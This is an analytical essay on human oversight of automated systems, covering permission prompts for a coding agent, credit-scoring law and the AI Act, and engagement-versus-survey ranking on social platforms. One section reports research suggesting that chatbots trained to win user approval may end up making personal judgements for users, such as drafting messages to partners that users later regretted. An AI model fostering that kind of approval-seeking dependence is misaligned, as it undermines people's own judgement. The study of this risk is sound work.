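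A planted error can test whether reviewers exercise judgement, since everyone can agree on what they should have done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. Claude Code normally asked users for permission before it ran a command, and they approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether they were careful, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe. So the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request contained a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

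Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful with files they could lose. But 13.6% is so low that it would take a lot of extra care to make the requests a dependable safeguard, and Bainbridge would have predicted the fall during a session.

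By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a whole task. A plan probably gives people more to disagree about than a single command does, so the two rates don't measure attention alone. Still, they suggest that users exercise more judgement when an agent asks one substantial question than when it asks a hundred small ones.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. If so, users who let the agent run without individual approvals may be exercising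 more judgement than those who approve each step. But interruptions show only the problems that users noticed.

### Asking a chatbot what to do

People who use an agent can at least inspect what it produces. When they hand over judgements about their own lives, they may have nothing to check except their own sense of what matters. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of people handing over such judgements in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. A Claude model rated each conversation for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, was leaving moral judgements to the AI, or was leaving it actions that ought to express the user's own values. The study calls these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards.

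Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, and seemed to send them largely unchanged. A few later said "it wasn't me" and regretted the messages.

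These numbers could be too high or too low. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, so many "moderate" cases could be mild. People who regret taking a chatbot's advice also don't usually return to tell it, so the numbers could miss their cases. Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had actually acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, and they regard that as a minimum.

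On this view, not all deference is a problem. Somebody who follows a doctor's advice, or forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS, can still live by their own values. The worry is about deference that stops people from doing so. This is narrower than loss of ability, the last part of the three-part test for tools, but it includes cases the test could miss. For example, a person may be able to write to their partner and still send a letter that doesn't express what they feel.

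Users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. So a company that trains its chatbot to earn approval could be training it to make people's judgements for them, and asking customers whether they are happy would not reveal the problem. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may prefer to be told what to do. But users give the thumbs-up right after the answer, before they have experienced the results of following it.

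### Making people answer first

If people accept advice because it is easier than thinking, a designer can make thinking harder to avoid by interrupting the quick response, a technique called cognitive forcing. The program may ask for the user's own answer before it shows the AI's, make the user wait, or show its advice only on request. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly compared with the more common remedy of explaining the AI's advice. Many people evidently don't read explanations critically, so the explanations give them no reason to reconsider.

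Buçinca and her co-authors found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. A company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction will therefore tend to drop the ones that make its customers think. The improvement in performance was also greater for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy mental effort, so the people who most need prompting to think may benefit least.

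Reducing over-reliance doesn't always improve decisions, because people can become too reluctant to accept good advice. The doctors in the seven clinical studies by Campagner and his co-authors had to answer before seeing the machine's answer, which may have made them too slow to accept its corrections. We can't tell from these studies whether it did, because they had no comparison group that saw the machine's answer first. They are a reason to require people to answer first only where they tend to accept too much, as with Claude Code's permission requests.

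### What the law counts as a decision

European law has had to decide whether a person who just passes on a machine's conclusion counts as a decision-maker. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person affected, that person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law allows it. Under the first two, the person affected can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

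The word "solely" appears to let a bank avoid the rule by putting an officer at the end of the process and claiming that she decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used a version of this defence when a woman known as OQ challenged it after a bank had refused her a loan. It argued that it had only calculated a score and that the bank had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this ruling depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The judges were also concerned that if the score were not a decision, applicants would lose their right to have the agency explain the score's logic, and the bank might not be able to explain it.

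The ruling is sensible because it depends on what the bank does with the score, not on who signs the letter. The same reasoning would seem to apply to an officer who accepts every score from her own bank's model, although the case concerned another company's score. But a high rate of agreement is an imperfect test, as with Claude Code's 97%, because an officer who studies every file and has a very good model will also agree with it in almost all cases. To tell her apart from someone who clicks without reading, a court would need to know how long she spends on each file, what information she has besides the score, and what happened when the score was wrong.

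Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, including most systems that score individuals' credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. This awareness is a modest defence, since a radiologist who knows about automation bias can still concentrate well for only half an hour.

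Article 14 doesn't bind these systems yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get technical standards, which may eventually spell out what effective oversight involves.

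### Oversight as an excuse

Some critics think such rules could make matters worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict only decisions made without a person, others require a person to make the final decision, and others call for "meaningful" review. Green argues that nearly all of them assume, against the evidence, that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.

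Green infers a second, more damaging flaw from the first. A government that wants to use an inaccurate or biased algorithm can answer critics by promising that an official will check every decision. This makes the algorithm acceptable without improving it. When the algorithm harms somebody, the agency and the software company can blame the official, who had little chance of preventing the harm. If Green is right, a benefits office that couldn't have defended using its algorithm alone can defend using it with a tired clerk reviewing the decisions, although they are much the same.

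He doesn't want the algorithm to run without the clerk. He would make the agency justify the algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit the justification to public review and approval. If the algorithm violates basic rights or can't be trusted, the agency shouldn't use it, even with a human check.

The best reply is that Green's evidence concerns people who check each decision as the system produces it, and humans can be involved in other ways. An official who hears appeals sees only disputed cases, so mistakes are much more common among them, and the applicant has a strong reason to bring facts that the algorithm never had. A baker who can show that the roadworks outside his shop have ended gives the official a broken-leg case, the kind in which overruling a formula makes most sense. Abolishing the human role because people are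 poor monitors would lose this benefit too. This doesn't justify routine checking, though, and appeals also miss mistakes, because many people who could win an appeal never make one and nobody appeals against a mistake in their favour.

Green's demand for evidence still holds after the reply, and it is easier to meet than it sounds. A bank could add a few files with known errors to the officer's pile, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and count how many she catches. It would have to add them sparingly and tell her afterwards which files they were. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators who see a machine fail too often, even when the failures are deliberate, stop trusting it when it is right.

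## Do clicks show what people want?

A bank can test whether an officer is paying attention by hiding a faulty file among her cases. A social media feed can't be tested this way because nobody could agree on the right order of posts. Whether a sister's holiday photograph should come before a stranger's political quarrel depends on what the reader wants, and the platform usually hasn't asked her. It does have a record of what she did, such as liking one post, watching another for forty seconds and scrolling past a third. This record is called engagement, and feeds rank posts mainly by predicting it.

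The idea that behaviour shows what people want comes from economics, where it is called revealed preference. It works well enough for many purposes. If a shopper buys oranges every week and never apples, a grocer can stock oranges without asking her. In a feed, the same assumption justifies letting a system choose for the reader. If her clicks show what she wants, a system that predicts them will pick roughly what she would have picked herself, given time to look through all the candidates, and she loses very little by not choosing. If they don't, the system may make a selection she would never have made.

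A platform that assumes clicks show what people want still has to decide how much each kind of behaviour counts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in 2023 X, formerly Twitter, gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a reply was down to 5. Users' behaviour could not have shown which number was right, and a furious reply counts as much as a grateful one. For a while, outsiders couldn't look up the weights. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 30 ranking weights in the code that X released in 2025, all set to zero because X had kept the real values out of the release.

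### Wants and shoulds

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue that designers confuse revealed preferences with "normative" ones, meaning what a person would rationally prefer. Normative preferences are close to reflective preferences, which a person would endorse after considering the relevant information. Their short commentary draws on decades of research in psychology and behavioural economics. They don't blame bad data or greed, since algorithms built by non-profits and governments fall short too.

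People act out of habit, for one thing. Most smokers want to quit, but a system that saw only their purchases would take them for satisfied customers. People also want different things at different times. Morewedge and colleagues write that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films, then stream the lowbrow ones that the algorithm recommends. The watch list contains their "shoulds" and the viewing history their "wants", and the algorithm learns from the second. (The research they cite for this dates from 2009, so it can't tell us much about Netflix now.)

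Their most convincing example doesn't depend on weak willpower. Employees save more for retirement if the money comes out of future pay rises than out of their present pay. An algorithm trained on the first arrangement would infer that people like saving, and one trained on the second would infer that they don't. People's behaviour is always a response to particular options presented in a particular way, and in a feed the platform controls the presentation.

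Deliberate behaviour may be better evidence of what people want than quick reactions. Morewedge and colleagues cite an audit of Facebook in which recommendations trained on what people looked at in their news feed were more biased against out-groups than recommendations trained on whom they befriended, a more deliberate choice. Li and Gao make a similar distinction on X, classing likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotations as thoughtful ones. Because X adds all the predictions together, a post can make up for few thoughtful responses with many quick ones. In their collection of tweets about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of the engagement with tweets linking to unreliable sources, compared with 46% for tweets linking to reliable sources with the same total engagement.

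In a simulation of X's ranking, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. Holding back each post until the system predicted that it would get enough replies and quotations reduced that advantage much more, with no loss of engagement. But this was a simulation, and I would not call a reply thoughtful merely because it takes longer than a like.

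### Two selves and one feed

Three of the seven researchers who wrote the 2023 commentary had already expressed the argument mathematically. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. Like the well-meaning host, the platform in the paper's model aims solely to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

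A user in the model has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item in the feed while its interest lasts, and after each item there is a chance q that it still wants more. Time spent elsewhere would be worth 1 per item, so an item she wants leaves her better off by v − 1 on average. The impulsive self only reacts, and after each item there is a chance p that it makes her go straight to the next one before she considers leaving. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p the "moreishness" of the content.

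Her session then has two parts. In the first, the reflective self is still interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, it has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for another p/(1 − p) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses the 1 that each would have been worth elsewhere. Adding the two parts together gives:

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

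expected net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. She wants ten items on average and gains half a unit from each, for a total of 5 units. The table shows how a session changes, once she has started it, as the content becomes more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Items she wanted | Items after that | Length of session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | +5 |
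| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | +4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | +2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

Between the second row and the last, the session grows from 11 items to 19 while her net benefit falls from 4 to minus 4. A platform that treated time spent as a sign of satisfaction would count the longer session as a success.

The last row never happens in the model, because the reflective self also decides whether to open the app and knows what a visit is worth on average. If that value is negative, she stays away, and both the length and the benefit are zero. A platform that kept raising p would therefore see sessions lengthen steadily from 10 items to 15 and then lose her altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "cold turkey". The longest session the platform can get from her brings her no benefit. The minus 4 applies to someone who misjudges how long she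 will stay, which is probably not unusual.

More engagement can also mean more benefit. With p back at 0.5, the platform might find posts that hold her real interest for longer, raising q from 0.9 to about 0.93. She would then want 14 items and see 15, for a net benefit of 6. The session in the table that was worth nothing to her was just as long, so the platform can't tell the two apart by timing them.

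Moreishness is not always bad, because gripping content is often good. Suppose each item's value rises with its pull, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Her benefit then rises from 5 when p is 0 to 6 when p is 0.5, and falls to zero when p is about 0.9. A platform that removed everything gripping would therefore leave her slightly worse off than one that kept p at 0.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second case involves no lack of self-control. For example, two good videos about mending a tap, worth 3 each, give her a net benefit of 4 after subtracting 1 per video for her time. Ten padded ones, worth 1.2 each, give her only 2, but she has to watch them all to learn how to do the repair. If nothing on offer is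 very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

A platform therefore needs to know which kind of content it has, and it can't find out from session length alone. It could count how many people visit at all. If fewer people come but those who do stay longer, the content is probably moreish. The platform could also put a reminder to take a break in the feed. Someone who is still interested will carry on, but someone who was scrolling only on impulse may leave. It could also survey users.

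Offering people a choice doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an extension of the model, the user picks from a menu, as on a video site with autoplay turned off. If anything on the menu appeals to her impulsive self, she picks it without further thought. If each title has a 20% chance of appealing to her this way, the chance that at least one does is 67% for a menu of five and 89% for a menu of ten. A longer menu therefore gives her reflective self better options but makes it less likely that she will choose reflectively.

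### What Twitter users said about their feeds

The model shows that engagement and benefit can differ, but not whether they do in practice. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm had chosen for each participant, and covered the page so that they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

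For each tweet, participants rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether the tweet was about a political or social issue. If it was, they also reported its leaning, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. That answer is a stated preference, which Milli and her co-authors could compare with the algorithm's prediction.

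Users choose which accounts to follow, so comparing the tweets the algorithm selects with the newest tweets from those accounts shows roughly what the algorithm adds to users' own choices. The differences below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
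| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most here. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. When asked, people also preferred the algorithm, but only slightly, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. This is decent evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people say they want from political tweets. It is also evidence that the algorithm did slightly better than a plain list for tweets in general, which people who cite the study against algorithms tend to leave out.

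The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets one by one is not much like scrolling. But the results were similar when Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 judge the content of the tweets.

The researchers also tested ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more. They then built a simulated timeline from the ten highest scorers out of about twenty. It was happier than the algorithm's timeline and less angry, partisan and hostile.

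Nearly all of the fall in partisanship, however, came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they wanted may therefore have given them a more agreeable feed with fewer tweets from people who disagreed with them.

But the simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them for engagement. People might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been any. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the timeline became much less hostile and did not lean further towards the reader's own side. So the problem may come from a crude version of the idea rather than the idea itself.

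### Later audits of X

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) got a partly contrary result in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, a study run in late 2023, after Twitter had become X. Their browser extension kept 243 people on the algorithmic feed for one week and the chronological feed for another. The algorithmic feed showed them less news, but the news came from sources that were less extreme, slightly more reliable and less aligned with the user's own politics. Users' opinions of the platform hardly changed.

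The two audits conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues rated the outlets that tweets linked to, while Milli and colleagues asked about the tweets themselves, and a furious tweet can link to a moderate newspaper. The platform may also have changed its algorithm between February and the end of the year.

The largest of these studies ran in the summer between them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 22% more from entertainment accounts. It also showed about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal ones.

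Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. It had no detectable effect on their wellbeing or on how they felt about the two parties. If longer use meant greater benefit, we might expect these people to have become a little happier. The result is only weak evidence against the revealed-preference assumption, because a question about life satisfaction is a blunt way to measure the effect of one app, but it doesn't support the assumption either.

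Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political views. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, while people who left it kept the accounts they already followed, which Gauthier and colleagues think explains the difference. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because those on the chronological feed had actively chosen it.

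This is a bigger problem for revealed preference than impulsiveness is. Following an account looks like one of the most deliberate things people do on social media, but it depends partly on what the algorithm has shown them. Milli and colleagues recognised that this also complicates the earlier audit, because the algorithm had partly determined which accounts appeared in their chronological comparison. A platform that treats behaviour as evidence of what people wanted all along is partly measuring the effects of its own past recommendations.

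*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which behaviour becomes data, the algorithm learns from the data and decides what people see, and what they see affects their behaviour. Lerman illustrates it with MusicLab, an experiment in which people rated songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads, a few became far more popular than the rest. Different songs could become popular under identical conditions, and quality, measured separately, was a poor predictor of which ones did. Although people freely chose what to download, the totals were a poor measure of which songs they would have liked best.

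Lerman also attributes political polarisation and poor mental health among teenagers to the same loop. The evidence from X doesn't support that so far, since Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between supporters of the two parties or on wellbeing. But seven weeks may have been too short to see an effect, and their participants were adults on one platform.

All three audits used data from 2023. X has since replaced the model that makes the predictions, though it still adds up predicted reactions to get a score, as Li and Gao point out. The audits' exact numbers therefore describe a version of the feed that is no longer in use.

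### Coins against clicks

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) measured both kinds of preference in the same people, American social media users aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react by instinct. Then they saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them by how much of each they would want in an ideal feed. They reacted to unreliable sources about as often as to reliable ones, but gave the reliable ones significantly more coins.

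The study can't show how common such a gap is. Its final sample had 20 people, and the researchers excluded four who showed no gap because they wanted to interview people who did. Going by their figures, 34 of the 38 people who reached that stage had a gap, but the definition was loose. People counted as having a gap if they reacted to a low-quality post and later gave that kind of post one coin or none. They had ten coins for eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so giving one coin was hardly a rejection. The researchers also created part of the difference by asking people to follow their instincts in one task but not the other.

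The interviews are more useful. Each participant used 15 real Facebook posts to arrange a feed for one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), and explained the choices aloud. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by the engagement they had received. The participants' feeds put trustworthy sources much nearer the top, and resembled the engagement ranking less than a random shuffle did.

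Their feeds were also about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, unlike the timeline that Milli and colleagues simulated. One participant put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content. Kim and colleagues take the mix as a sign that ranking by stated preference needn't produce echo chambers. They may be right, but their participants were designing a feed for somebody else with a researcher listening, and it is easier to recommend balanced content than to read it. The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study were rating tweets for themselves.

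Four of the 20 built something close to an engagement feed. Two did it on purpose, thinking as a company would about how to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they ended up with attention-grabbing posts.

### Neither signal is the truth

People's stated preferences can be as misleading as their clicks. Someone who tells a researcher that she wants more science and less gossip may be describing the person she would like to be, or the person she would like the researcher to see. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by not labelling any posts as unreliable and by using invented readers, but they still accept that "true" preferences may be impossible to establish. Morewedge and colleagues criticise clicks but reject replacing them with surveys, because people often can't explain why they prefer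 one thing to another.

Survey answers don't necessarily express reflective preferences either. Someone who has just rated nineteen tweets will probably not think hard about the twentieth. Milli and colleagues also suspect that political loyalty is partly a considered preference, in which case some of the Twitter users might still have wanted to hear mostly from their own side after an hour's thought. Whether a platform should go along with that preference depends on what is good for society, which can't be determined by measuring what users want.

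In their two-selves model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, and treat the impulsive self as an obstacle. This is plausible for the guest with the potato chips, but less so for a nurse who comes home from a night shift and watches a baking contest instead of the documentary on her watch list. Morewedge and colleagues mention people like her, who value learning about the economy but can manage only sport and entertainment after work. On reflection, she might defend watching the baking contest, and she might have added the documentary to her list without thinking.

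I still think stated preferences deserve more weight than most feeds give them, mainly because they go wrong in different ways from clicks. Habit inflates only the clicks, while a wish to look serious inflates only the stated preferences. When the two agree, as they roughly did for Twitter's tweets overall, a platform can be fairly confident that it is showing people what they want. When they disagree, as they did about politics, the platform knows that predicting engagement is not enough, but not which measure to believe. The nurse's documentary may have been on her list since March because she never has the energy to watch it, or because she only liked the idea of it. Her viewing history would be the same in both cases, but she can probably say which is true.

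## What changes when a platform surveys its users?

The nurse could probably say whether she still wants to see the documentary, so the obvious remedy is to ask her. Several large platforms now do something similar with item-level surveys, which are questions in the feed about a single post or video. Only a few people answer them, but the answers can affect what everyone sees.

### From a few answers to everyone's feed

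Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, explain how TikTok does it. Some viewers get a short question in their feed, such as whether they liked a video they have just watched. A model learns from the replies to predict what any user would answer about any video, including users who have never replied to a survey. The ranking algorithm then adds these predictions to its usual ones:

score = (weight × predicted chance of a survey answer) + scores for likes, follows and so on

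In the earlier example, the sister's holiday photograph scored 0.15 and the stranger's political quarrel 0.19. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the reader would say she liked the photograph and a 30% chance for the quarrel. If the platform gives this prediction a weight of 0.2, the photograph moves ahead, 0.27 to 0.25. If the weight is 0.1, the quarrel stays ahead, 0.22 to 0.21. The platform still has to decide how much a survey answer should count compared with a click, which it can't learn from the survey.

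The people who reply also aren't typical. TikTok has a second model that estimates how likely each person is to reply, and it gives more weight to answers from people who rarely reply. Suppose 10,000 people see a survey about a video. Half of them like surveys, and 4% of this group reply, giving 200 answers, 160 of them favourable. Only 1% of the other half reply, giving 50 answers, 20 of them favourable. In the raw count, 72% of the answers are favourable. If each answer from the first group stands for 25 people and each from the second for 100, the figure drops to 60%. The weighted figure is better, but it could still be wrong if the people in the second group who replied were unusually annoyed.

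Survey answers are rare. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, surveys appear on about 0.5% of video views and people click on fewer than 2% of them, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer about once every hundred days at most. Kuaishou also waits until a person has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it doesn't survey people who swipe away at once.

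### Facebook's True Interest model

In January 2026 Meta described the User True Interest Survey model, a system of this kind for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta reweights the answers, reduces each one to yes or no, and trains a small model to predict them. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's predictions of how the person will behave. The ranking system then gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and moves down those with low predicted interest.

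The surveys first showed how poorly Facebook had been identifying videos that matched a person's interests. Its earlier heuristic, or rule of thumb, had a precision of 48.3%, which means that viewers said more than half of the videos it picked did not match their interests.

| Measure | What it means | Old heuristic | True Interest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
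| Precision | Share of the videos picked as matches that were matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Share of the real matches that it picked | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39 of every 100 videos in the evaluation were real matches. The heuristic picked about 37 videos, of which 18 were matches, while the new model picked about 41, of which 26 were. A program that never called anything a match would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the heuristic. So the new model is a large improvement on a very weak baseline, but it still misses a third of what people say interests them.

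Meta then tested the model on over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. If these are relative changes and about 39% of videos received high ratings before, that share would have risen to about 41%. Meta's announcement doesn't give margins of error or the length of the test.

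The better ratings are partly to be expected, since Meta had trained the model to predict answers to that question. The rise in engagement is more interesting, because together with the higher ratings it suggests that people were seeing more of what they wanted, not just more of what they couldn't stop looking at. But the question was about interest, and people would probably also say that the things they can't stop looking at match their interests closely.

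### The same company, a different question

Other researchers at Meta had already found that the choice of question matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used answers from 18 countries to compare three questions about recommended videos. One was the interest question from the True Interest model. Another asked whether the video had been worth the person's time. The third, which they called Retentive Relevance, asked how likely the person was to return to the platform for more posts like it.

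One study tested which survey answer best predicted whether a person would return the next day. A model that used no survey answers, only data such as the person's activity over the past 28 days, was right 78% of the time. The study then added survey answers to the model, one question at a time.

| Question added to the model | Number of answers | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
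|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return for more like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Matches your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. This is unsurprising, because the researchers asked people to predict whether they would come back and then checked whether they did. The result doesn't make the question a better measure of what the video was worth to the person, since people can also correctly predict that they will continue a habit that is bad for them, such as smoking.

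Asking users whether they will return measures something the platform wants, because it earns money from visits. It may also measure what users want, since people often go back to things they value, but those who go back out of habit would give the same answer. Asking whether something was "worth your time" comes closer to measuring the user's benefit, but a company that chose its survey question by how well it predicted return would drop this one.

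In the live version, the ranking algorithm boosted a video if its predicted chance of a "likely" answer was above 76% and demoted it if the chance was below 38%. Videos in between kept their scores. The researchers set the lower limit so that about 60% of demotions would be correct and 40% mistaken, though videos just under the limit lost very little.

During the 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or about three extra visits in every 10,000. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. The question about returning hardly affected how often people returned, but it reduced the number of videos they objected to. That is a better result for users than the question's wording suggests, perhaps because a video that makes people less willing to come back has often annoyed them.

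In the first version of the paper, Bakhshi and colleagues made large claims based on this, including that such systems could serve users' "long-term interests and values". In the final version, published in May 2026, they changed the phrase to "stated interests and values". They also accepted that next-day return and a two-week test can't establish any longer-run benefit to users, though they kept "Long-Term User Value" in the title.

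An older episode at Facebook shows that acting on survey answers can conflict with a company's interests. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reported that the company had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call posts bad if they reached many people. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts. People then saw less objectionable content. An internal summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", meaning that people opened Facebook less often.

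The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman said the company never made such changes solely because of their effect on time spent. Even so, both versions used the same answers from users, and the company chose the one that gave them less weight.

### What the industry knew in 2024

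*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what people inside the platforms had learned up to then. The team held a one-day workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms and several research institutions, and wrote down propositions with whatever public evidence they could find. Five of the seven platforms were already using item-level surveys. The table lists the propositions most relevant to this section.

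| Proposition in 2024 | Evidence at the time | Newer work |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more than a chronological feed does | Strong: long experiments on several platforms | Doesn't test it, since the new models are additions to engagement ranking |
| Answers depend on the wording | Experience of several participants | Supports it: only one of Meta's three questions helped predict return |
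| Content that does well in surveys tends to be of higher quality | Some: in a Facebook test, using "worth your time" to rank political posts cut views of misinformation by 12% | Supports it: fewer reports and rule violations |
| Using survey answers in ranking can help retention | Private reports, with no clear public evidence | Supports it, but the published effects are tiny |
| Ranking changes seldom have a measurable effect on overall satisfaction or wellbeing | Large experiments, with effects on wellbeing and similar outcomes typically below 0.05 standard deviations | Doesn't test it |

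The biggest change is in the fourth row. Meta reports a 0.03% rise in sessions, and Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou's survey model raised a seven-day retention measure by about 0.04% in a week-long test, while watch time rose by about 0.5%. Meta also reports better retention from the True Interest model but doesn't say how much better. All of these results come from companies describing systems that worked. Participants at the 2024 workshop said that some of their survey models had not been linked to retention, and companies have little reason to publish results like that. The newer work therefore shows that surveys can help a platform keep its users, but it doesn't show how often they do.

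I find the last row more worrying. All of these tests measured behaviour or answers about single videos, so they could not show whether someone who rated each video slightly higher than before still felt she had wasted the evening.

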